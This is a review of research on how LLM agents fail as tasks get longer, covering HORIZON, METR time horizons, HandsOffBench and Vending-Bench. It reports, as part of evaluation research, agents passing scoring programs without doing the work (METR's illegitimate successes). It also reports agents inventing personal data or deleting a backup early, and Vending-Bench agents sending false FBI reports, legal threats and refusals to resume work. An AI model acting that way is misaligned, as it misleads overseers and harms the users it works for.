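Enforcing the declared type helped a lot on ALFWorld, somewhat on SWE-bench and not at all on WebArena. Part of the problem is that the models chose plan types badly. When the team shuffled a model's choices among the tasks, its success rate stayed about the same, so the choices contained no detectable information about which type of plan each task needed. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, DeepSeek did better with no plan than with one it was free to ignore.

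The conditions did not use equal amounts of computation either. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, search tried an average of 3.3 plans per task, and both search and hierarchical execution generally used more tokens and model calls than the other methods. To check whether extra attempts explained the gain, the team ran plain ReAct three times on each task and let the same language model pick the best run. This raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld only to 52.6%. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs solved it gives 60.0%, still far below 91.8%, so extra attempts can't explain most of the ALFWorld result.

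On SWE-bench, extra attempts might explain the gain. Three ReAct runs with a judge solved 41.0% of the tasks, practically the same as enforcing the declared type and three points below the hierarchical program. The comparison is rough because this control matches the number of attempts in search but not the number of tokens the hierarchical program uses. Predefined and sequential execution, which make only one attempt, solved 55.6% and 63.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48.0% for Plan+ReAct. On SWE-bench, they solved 37.2% and 39.5%, compared with 36.0%. Structure alone seems to add perhaps 8 to 15 percentage points on household chores and very little on bug fixing.

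Search also depends on being able to start over for each attempt. This is easy in a simulation and often possible with code, but an agent that has paid a nonrefundable $500 for a room can't undo the payment before trying the next plan.

The programs enforce only the order in which steps start. Because that order is guaranteed, the team didn't apply its matching rule to these runs, but the agents often didn't finish their plans. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had 13.7 steps on average, of which the agent completed 2.0, and it completed the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks. A rule requiring every step, like the one for Plan+ReAct, would fail nearly all of these runs, yet this type fixed the most bugs. Either most of the planned steps were unnecessary or the count missed a good deal of work, and in both cases the length of the plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

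Plan quality was hardly more informative. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time. Within each type of plan, the correlation between grade and success was at most 0.18. Most plans got high grades, which would lower the correlation in any case, but a person who reads one plausible plan after another also sees little variation in quality.

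### Execution with the plan supplied

In these experiments a bad plan and bad execution can both cause a failure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the first cause by giving the model everything except the execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total:

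$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}]$$

Here, $D$ is the dictionary, $k_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th word of turn $t$, and $K$ is the number of words per turn. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after the first turn is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total after the second turn is −39. The agent is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to compute the sums.

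With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right so far. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones in both families tested. Since the task requires no planning or outside knowledge, size must also make models more reliable at routine work.

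Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. They considered that the growing length of the context might be enough to lower accuracy, or that the model might be *self-conditioning*, meaning that its own earlier errors in the context make it more likely to err again.

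To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers gave models an altered record of earlier turns, in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, and only self-conditioning can explain this, because the length stayed the same. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors still lowered their accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

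Reasoning before answering did remove the effect, at least in this experiment. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so they seem to have avoided the influence of the old errors without having to detect them. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked less well, because it used up the context faster and the models sometimes made new errors while checking. Deleting all but the latest turns helped, but only because a running total needs nothing older, whereas an agent organising a lunch still needs to know the budget.

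Reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could add in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, so the original worry about simple, lengthy execution probably applies mainly to models that answer without reasoning.

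It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real projects. The team read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on a shopping test and 20% on a test of general assistants. This is weak evidence, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its own history or may simply have no better idea, and one can't tell which without rewriting the history. But the newer models that took over a badly invested fund often failed to sell the old stocks, so an inherited record can still mislead an agent on tasks more complicated than addition.

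### Three layers of a web task

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, also supplied agents with plans, but tested them on live websites. They split the work into a high-level plan of subgoals, the low-level clicks and typing that achieve each subgoal, and replanning when a subgoal fails. They used experts' notes on the essential steps to prepare reference plans for 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The main model was GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model.

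The model's own plans were mostly reasonable. They left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans and had an exact counterpart for 60.6%. Most of the rest were split into smaller steps. The model tended to write too much, with 5.5 subgoals per plan compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29.4% of its steps had no counterpart in the human plans. The share of these extra steps fell to 15.4% when the model had to write its subgoals in PDDL.

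When given the human plans, the agent completed every subgoal on only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, at 29.2% and 17.3%. If poor planning had been the main obstacle, good plans should have removed it. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck.

The errors were basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it opened a web address directly, the address led nowhere 32% of the time. One action in six took place on a site other than the one the task required. Some of these errors depend on the harness. The model's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out which page element to use, but only 2% of the time when it chose from a numbered list. Even with the list, though, it often picked an arbitrary item when it was unsure.

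One round of replanning substantially improved the success rate, although the new plans resembled the human ones less than the first plans did. For plans in ordinary language, the share of exact counterparts fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. A plan that an agent writes after looking around a site can take account of what is there. It may also omit subgoals that are already complete, which the comparison would count as missing. This is another reason not to treat departure from a plan as failure, even when an expert wrote the plan. However, replanning also gives the agent a second try, so some of the gain may come from the extra actions.

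GPT-5 nano also judged whether the subgoals and tasks, including its own, were complete, and the researchers checked only a sample of its verdicts by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. These small models probably do leave most tasks unfinished even when they have a good plan, but the study doesn't establish this for larger models.

### Where planning ends and execution begins

All four studies compare an agent's actions with a written plan, so they can locate failures that a success rate would hide. But they draw the line between plan and execution in different places. In the running-total task, a step is one lookup and one addition. In the web study, three subgoals stand for about seven actions, and the agent has to work out which menu leads to the store finder, which is itself planning on a smaller scale. In the plan for the lunch, "Book a room" is a single line, and reading the terms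 and noticing the rule about caterers count as execution. The less detailed a plan is, the more of its difficulty will show up as execution failure, which is part of the reason researchers disagree over whether planning or execution fails first.

The tasks are also short. Expert demonstrations of the ALFWorld chores average between four and nine actions, depending on the chore type, and 455 of the 500 SWE-bench bugs would take a programmer less than an hour. Few of the tasks have conflicting goals, and the running total cannot have any, since adding one number never undoes another. In a task with real conflicts, an agent that follows its plan exactly may do worse than one that abandons it. STRIPS, for example, carried out its plan for the three blocks perfectly, but the plan contained wasted moves.

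## Experiments that lengthen the task

Most tasks in those experiments were short, so the experiments can't show how long a task must be before an agent that handles short ones begins to fail. To find that length, Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a collection of more than 700 tasks that lengthen in controlled steps. They define a task's horizon as the fewest actions an optimal agent would need to complete it. The tasks cover four domains: websites, an operating system's command line, databases, and a simulated robot that handles blocks.

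### Growing a task in depth and breadth

*Depth extension* inserts necessary steps between the existing ones. In the lunch project, for instance, the agent might have to get a manager's approval before each payment. One extension typically adds one or two permission checks to a command-line task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. *Breadth extension* joins several independent tasks into one job, as if the agent had to organise the lunch, renew the parking permits and order printer paper. At extension level $s$, the horizons are

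$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s), \qquad H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here, $\Delta(s)$ is the number of actions the inserted steps require. The term $\varepsilon(s)$ covers the extra work of handling several tasks at once, such as checking that stacking some cubes hasn't knocked a cylinder out of place. The team considers depth better for the command line and databases, where the starting state is fixed, and breadth better for websites and robots.

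The published curves show results for two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, averaged over three runs. Success generally held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply until the agents failed almost every task. The drop came after very few extensions on websites, but later on the command line and in databases. Agents did badly on the robot tasks after even a small extension. For example, an agent may reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when the task requires three moves in a row.

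A plateau followed by a drop in the success rate suggests that steps become riskier as the task grows. If every step carried the same risk, as the compounding formula assumes, each extra step would remove the same proportion of the remaining successes, so the largest absolute losses would come first.

The horizontal axis complicates this because it counts extensions, not actions. One extension on a website is another task, which may take eight actions, while one on the command line may be a single permission check. The breaking points of the four domains are therefore not comparable as lengths. Extensions within a domain may also add different numbers of actions, so part of the sudden drop could be a steady decline that the axis compresses. Plotting success against $H^*$ would show how much of the drop is due to this compression.

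### Seven kinds of failure

The team also sorted the failures into seven categories. It marks the last three in the table as rare on short tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A shell command fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the error and issues more commands that depend on the change. |
| Instruction | A user asks for "churned" customers. The agent counts anyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, although the company defines the word differently. |
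| False assumption | The agent must not invent personal information, but it enters a made-up name and email address in a contact form, assuming that placeholders are acceptable. |
| Planning error | While moving a database, the agent deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The user says never to touch the payments tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in its context. |
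| History error accumulation | An early table includes deleted records by mistake. Every later analysis reuses the table and gives inflated results. |
| Memory limitation | While scrolling through a list of contributors, the agent loses the earlier counts because they no longer fit in its context. |

"Catastrophic forgetting" normally refers to a network losing old skills when it learns new ones. Here it means that the agent ignores information still in its context, whereas in memory limitation the information is gone. The two problems need different remedies. The file of lasting rules that Anthropic recommends can restore lost information, but an agent that overlooks a limit may overlook a second copy too.

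Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow, but a language model categorized the failed runs, and the evidence that its labels are reliable is limited. Two experts who labelled the same 40 runs had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, while the model had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator on 40 runs. The model therefore agreed with one person more than the two experts agreed with each other, which suggests that it applied a particular interpretation of the categories. Forty runs are also too few to test most of the 28 combinations of seven categories and four domains well.

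### Whether better models would move the drop

The paper concludes that larger or stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and that developers should work on planning, memory and control during execution. This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The curves compare GPT-5-mini, the small version of its family, with Claude 4 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, rather than a series of models of increasing strength. The gap between the two shrank after the drop in three of the four domains, as one would expect when both agents fail nearly every task. It would be more useful to know whether stronger models reach the drop later. Larger models did last considerably longer in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

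Better evidence comes from software building. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test that Replit, whose agents build software, uses to choose its models. An agent builds 17 web products through a total of 241 feature requests. A second agent then uses each finished product in a browser to work through a list of test plans, and the build passes only if every plan passes. Over three releases of one model family, the share of passing builds rose from 3% to 53% on the products Replit has made public, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The releases differ in training as well as size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. But the improvement makes it hard to argue that long tasks will stay out of reach until somebody designs better planning and memory modules.

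The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. As in the travel tests, much of that gap arises because small failure rates compound. Each product has 32 test plans on average, and $0.98^{32}$ is about 52%, so the best result is somewhat higher than it would be if errors were independent.

Evidence is mixed on whether to improve the harness instead. On *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, pass rates varied by 47.9 percentage points between models and only 8.3 between harnesses. But among the five best models, they varied by 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so for anyone already using a top model, the harness matters about as much as the choice of model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding more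 structure around a model does not consistently make it more reliable.

### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

HORIZON lengthens a task by adding new parts, which may be harder than the old ones. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes a comparison that avoids this problem.

The benchmark has 32 everyday projects, which the researchers collected from people with varied backgrounds and adapted to a simulated world with 70 web applications. The subtasks depend on each other, as in the lunch project, where the invitations need the room's address and the caterer's order needs the number of acceptances. A later stage may use the agent's earlier decisions, computed values or files, and a whole project can take thousands of steps. Software checks the final state of the applications and files against an average of 195 criteria per project.

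The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished any project.

An agent could be very useful and still score zero, because a project counts as finished only if the agent meets every criterion. An agent that met each of 195 criteria 99% of the time, independently, would finish only 14% of projects, or four or five of the 32. The subtask rates are more worrying, because the best agent left well over half of the subtasks incomplete or incorrect.

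The researchers then gave agents some of the subtasks on their own and scored them by the same criteria. The agents did substantially worse on these subtasks within a complete project than in isolation. In most studies of length, the long tasks differ from the short ones in content, so a lower score may only mean that the long tasks contain harder work. Here only the surroundings change, so the difficulty of the subtask can't explain the difference. Zhao's arithmetic chains also kept the work the same, and a model did worse on 24 steps when another 24 followed, but the chains were nothing like an everyday project.

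Length still combines three possible causes of failure in this comparison. Late in a project, the agent has a long context, which may lower its accuracy. It may also have made a mistake earlier. If it booked the wrong room, its forty invitations will give the wrong address and fail the check, even though it wrote them properly. Or it may have stopped before reaching the subtask. One could separate the effect of context from the other two by starting the agent in the middle of a project with a long but correct history, much as Sinha and colleagues did when they rewrote the record of earlier sums. If the agent then did as well as it does on the subtask in isolation, earlier mistakes or early stopping would explain the failures in the full project.

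This result appears to contradict *APIFlow-Bench*, where models passed far more of the 20-subtask workflows than their pass rates on the individual subtasks predicted. Grading probably accounts for much of the difference, since agents in *APIFlow-Bench* could skip subtasks that turned out not to matter, while HandsOffBench scores the outcome of every subtask.

### People on long tasks

*UltraHorizon* (2025) provides a rough comparison between agents and people on long tasks. Its environments reveal only part of their state, and the player has to explore to discover the hidden rules. Agents made more than 60 tool calls in a standard run and more than 400, on average, in the heaviest setting. The 33 human participants averaged 26.5 points, and the best model averaged 14.3.

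The agents tended to settle on an early assumption and keep following a narrow strategy, which the paper calls *in-context locking*. A planner that does this fails to revise its plan. For example, an agent that decided on its first day that every venue requires in-house catering would keep comparing kitchens and never ask about room B.

People clearly did better, but this doesn't show that length was the reason. They may be better at working out hidden rules, in which case they would also lead on a version with ten tool calls. According to the paper, simple scaling is unlikely to close the gap. This prediction has the same weakness as HORIZON's, since the best models tested are now more than a year old.

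### METR's time horizon

Forecasters rely mostly on measurements by METR, which compares many tasks of different lengths and does not lengthen any of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
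2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% where $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$. In practice, that length has been about a quarter to a sixth of $h$, so an agent with a horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% chance on tasks that take a person two or three hours.

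METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of twelve hours. The leading model a few weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is faster than the earlier estimate of seven months that OpenAI cited.

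In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November, with tasks that would take people far longer. The exponential growth continued, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

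### How far to trust the longest tasks

The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. When an agent succeeds at most of the tasks, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The January version of the set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

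Scores on long tasks are also less certain, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's people were systematically faster or slower than typical ones. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is longer than the successful times suggest. It remains untested whether METR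 gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compares this with how long the task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the trend, but the range where difficulty hardly rises is well below the horizons of current models.

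An agent can have a 12-hour horizon and still finish none of 32 everyday projects. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and their lengths are based on how long they would take someone new to the work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It also doesn't count a string of unrelated jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems have a length of one hour. By that rule, HORIZON's breadth extension would lengthen a task only by the small overhead of keeping the jobs apart.

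### The half-life reading

Ord originally interpreted these figures as a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, which has the same form as radioactive decay. Ord pointed out that the 50% horizon would then be a true half-life, the same from any point in the task. The proposal was attractive because a single number would give the success rate at any task length. It also offered a possible explanation, that a long task is a series of subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole.

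Ord gave up the constant rate after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The risk per minute is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) reports that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger $\lambda$, which lowers the risk at every point, but about the same $k$.

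An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 6% chance of success on a 48-hour task if its failure rate is constant, and a 20% chance if $k = 0.6$. A person with the same horizon and $k = 0.37$ would have a 31% chance. On short tasks, $k = 0.6$ implies lower reliability than a constant failure rate does. With a constant rate, the agent is 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes, whereas with $k = 0.6$ it is that reliable only on tasks of less than 40 seconds.

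The 40-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull distribution but gives a task length for 99% reliability that is about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these lengths are "deeply uncertain". This is a serious gap in knowledge because people who let agents handle bookings and payments need reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

METR's repeated runs provide another argument against the half-life. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if it failed at random at a constant rate, it would succeed about half the time on any task near that length, and fewer than one task in ten would turn out the same way in all six runs. Most of the variation is therefore between tasks,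 which supports Zhao's alternative explanation, that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones.

GPT-5's failures on two-hour jobs are not random. On a third of these jobs, running it several times in the hope of getting one successful run won't help. On another third, it succeeds again and again, so a person who happens to test it on one of those will think it far more dependable than it is.

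### Planning, memory or execution

HORIZON attributes failures on long tasks mainly to planning and memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues blame short-sighted early choices, and in-context locking also starts with a premature decision. The execution studies found that agents fail even when they have a good plan. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, likewise points to execution errors that accumulate in agents that are good at short tasks. These findings conflict less than they appear to.

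Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams classify errors. HORIZON's "planning error" covers mistakes in single actions as well as in plans. One example is an agent that must find the answer with the most votes on a website but forgets to change the sorting from "New" to "Top". Aghzal and colleagues, in their web study, count choosing a menu option as low-level execution, so one team could attribute a failure to planning and the other could attribute the same failure to execution.

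Even within one set of categories, the label depends on which part of a failure the labeller focuses on. Suppose a user asks an agent to change the permissions on all files except the user's own, and the agent changes them on every file. HORIZON classifies a case like this as an instruction failure, because the agent misread the exception. It classifies almost the same case as a planning error, because the agent should have identified the eligible files first. A third version, in which the agent guesses who owns the files without checking, is a false assumption. The team allows several labels for one run and considers this an advantage, since a planning error may result from a forgotten constraint. That is reasonable for diagnosing a single run, but when someone adds up the labels to find the dominant cause, the answer depends on which contributing causes the judge chose to mark.

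The choice of task also limits which failures can occur. An agent that adds numbers from a dictionary has nothing to plan, so Sinha and colleagues could only find failures of execution. Wang, Wu and colleagues used a knowledge graph in which every move works, which leaves little to get wrong except the choice of moves, and that is where they found failures. HORIZON's depth extension adds steps the agent must order and constraints it must remember, which creates more chances for planning and memory failures.

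The studies also used different models. Aghzal and colleagues mainly used GPT-5 nano, and a model that clicks as badly as it did will fail at execution regardless of its plans. A stronger model clicks well enough to continue until a poor decision made an hour earlier causes it to fail. The main cause of failure would then change as models improve, and each study would be right about the generation of models it tested.

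Changing one thing and observing the result is a better way to find a cause than labelling failures afterwards. Aghzal and colleagues supplied GPT-5 nano with the plan, and it still failed most of its tasks, so planning was not its only problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues forced a correct first move, after which all their methods performed equally well. But the two studies used different models and different tasks. A stronger experiment would give one capable agent the same long projects under several conditions, with a correct plan in some runs, regular reminders of every constraint in others, and automatic repair of failed actions in a third group. Projects with a separate check for each subtask, like those in HandsOffBench, would show where each kind of help took effect. Until somebody runs such an experiment, there is little basis for predicting how a given agent's performance will decline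 as tasks get longer, and Chen and colleagues' survey found no theory that predicts it.

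## Long runs in simulated businesses and real projects

Some developers have let agents run for days or weeks, or through a simulated year of business, and published the results. These runs come closest to the projects people would like to delegate, but many were done only once, and researchers need repeated runs to compare conditions.

### The first task-list agents

A few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two programs called AutoGPT and BabyAGI drew a lot of attention by letting the model write its own to-do list and work through it. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, wrote BabyAGI after noticing that people were using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder". Fortune (2023) reported that he first hoped to automate a whole company. According to Fast Company Middle East, he modelled the program on his own working day, in which he starts with the first item on his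 list, adds tasks as they come up and reorders the list at night.

Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describes a loop in which the language model has three jobs:

1. It carries out the first task on the list, with the stored results of earlier tasks to draw on.
2. It creates new tasks in response to the result.
3. It puts the list in a new order, and the loop starts again.

IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* gives much the same steps for AutoGPT, plus an evaluation of progress.

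BabyAGI's loop ends when the list is empty or a stop condition applies, but the second step keeps refilling the list. If each finished task adds $m$ new ones on average, and $m$ is below 1, a list of $k$ tasks leads to an expected total of

$$\frac{k}{1-m}$$

If each completed task adds $m$ new tasks on average, five initial tasks lead to an expected total of 25 when $m = 0.8$ and 100 when $m = 0.95$. If $m$ is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. A model can nearly always suggest something else worth doing, so agents tended to split tasks into smaller ones or repeat the same searches until the user stopped them.

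The lists were impressive because GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about what a marketing campaign or a business plan involves. But Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that the agents of the time could do little beyond making lists, and that users who got working code out of BabyAGI had to give it a lot of help. That fits GPT-4's results on formal puzzles, where it solved about a third of the problems with three to five blocks.

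### A vending machine in a simulation

For almost two years, the evidence on long runs consisted mainly of such anecdotes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced a test that anyone could repeat. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems by having them run businesses. For the test, they chose a job in which each task is easy.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and sets prices. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, restocks the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about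 25 million tokens.

Each model had five runs. Net worth is the cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of session) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
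| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average combines very different runs. In the best one, it tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product, worked out that weekends were busier, and kept to the same routine throughout. In the worst, it never sold anything and lost $24 in twelve daily fees. It made a profit in three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four, so an owner who cared most about not losing money might have preferred o3-mini despite its much lower average.

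The comparison with a person is rough because the only participant got through 67 simulated days in five hours, while Sonnet's runs averaged about 124 days. Sonnet still earned more per day, roughly $14 compared with $5. But a single participant can't show how much people vary. Backlund and Petersson predict, but did not show, that people would be far more consistent, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played.

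### How the runs broke down

Many of the failures started with the same small mistake of trying to restock the machine too early. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent told its helper to restock. The goods hadn't arrived, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited until the afternoon and tried again.

In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist, announced that the business was closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When it received further reminders to continue, it insisted that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had taken its money without delivering. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. o3-mini began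 typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which has no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

Wang, Wen and colleagues would call these runs contaminated but not irreversibly failed, since the goods were on their way and most of the money was still in the account. Recovery was rare. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then started writing a story about an agent that reluctantly checks its inbox. While writing it, the model reread the delivery email, noticed the date, restocked the machine and made some sales.

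The apparent panic or despair in these transcripts may arise because an inbox full of escalating complaints makes another complaint the most likely continuation. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect, in which errors in a model's own record made further errors more likely. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation, but one could replace the complaints in a stalled run with a neutral note that the delivery was late and see whether the agent goes back to work.

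### Whether full memory was to blame

The harness gave the agent only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, plus a notepad and two databases for saving information. One might suspect that agents broke down once their history passed that limit and old information began to drop out.

The timing doesn't support the idea that agents stop making sales because their history fills up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history was full by day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its history filled on day 32, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped on day 25, though its history would not have been full until day 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than agents that could see 10,000.

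Nine averages are not much data for a correlation. They are good evidence that a long input alone is not enough to cause a breakdown, but weaker evidence against lost information, because once an agent's history is full, a fact can drop out at any time, and the agent may not need it until weeks later. Being able to store the fact didn't guarantee that the agent would use it. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read one back, and agents with shorter histories did not use the memory tools noticeably more.

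### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run and lasts a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close down, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

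By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model with METR's 12-hour horizon, averaged $8,018. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that affected every model in the first version. Their runs also vary less in proportion to the average. The leaderboard gives Astra's balance as plus or minus $1,074, or about 7%, though the figure for Opus 5 is 19%. So long runs do not inevitably end in the breakdowns seen in early 2025, which were a limitation of the models at that time.

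Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's balance. A model can stay on task for a year without running the business well. Andon Labs reports that the top models run it better mainly by finding good prices, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers.

Newer models don't always do better. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol came second to Astra with $14,428. Each GPT-6 Sol run cost $104, compared with $810 for Astra.

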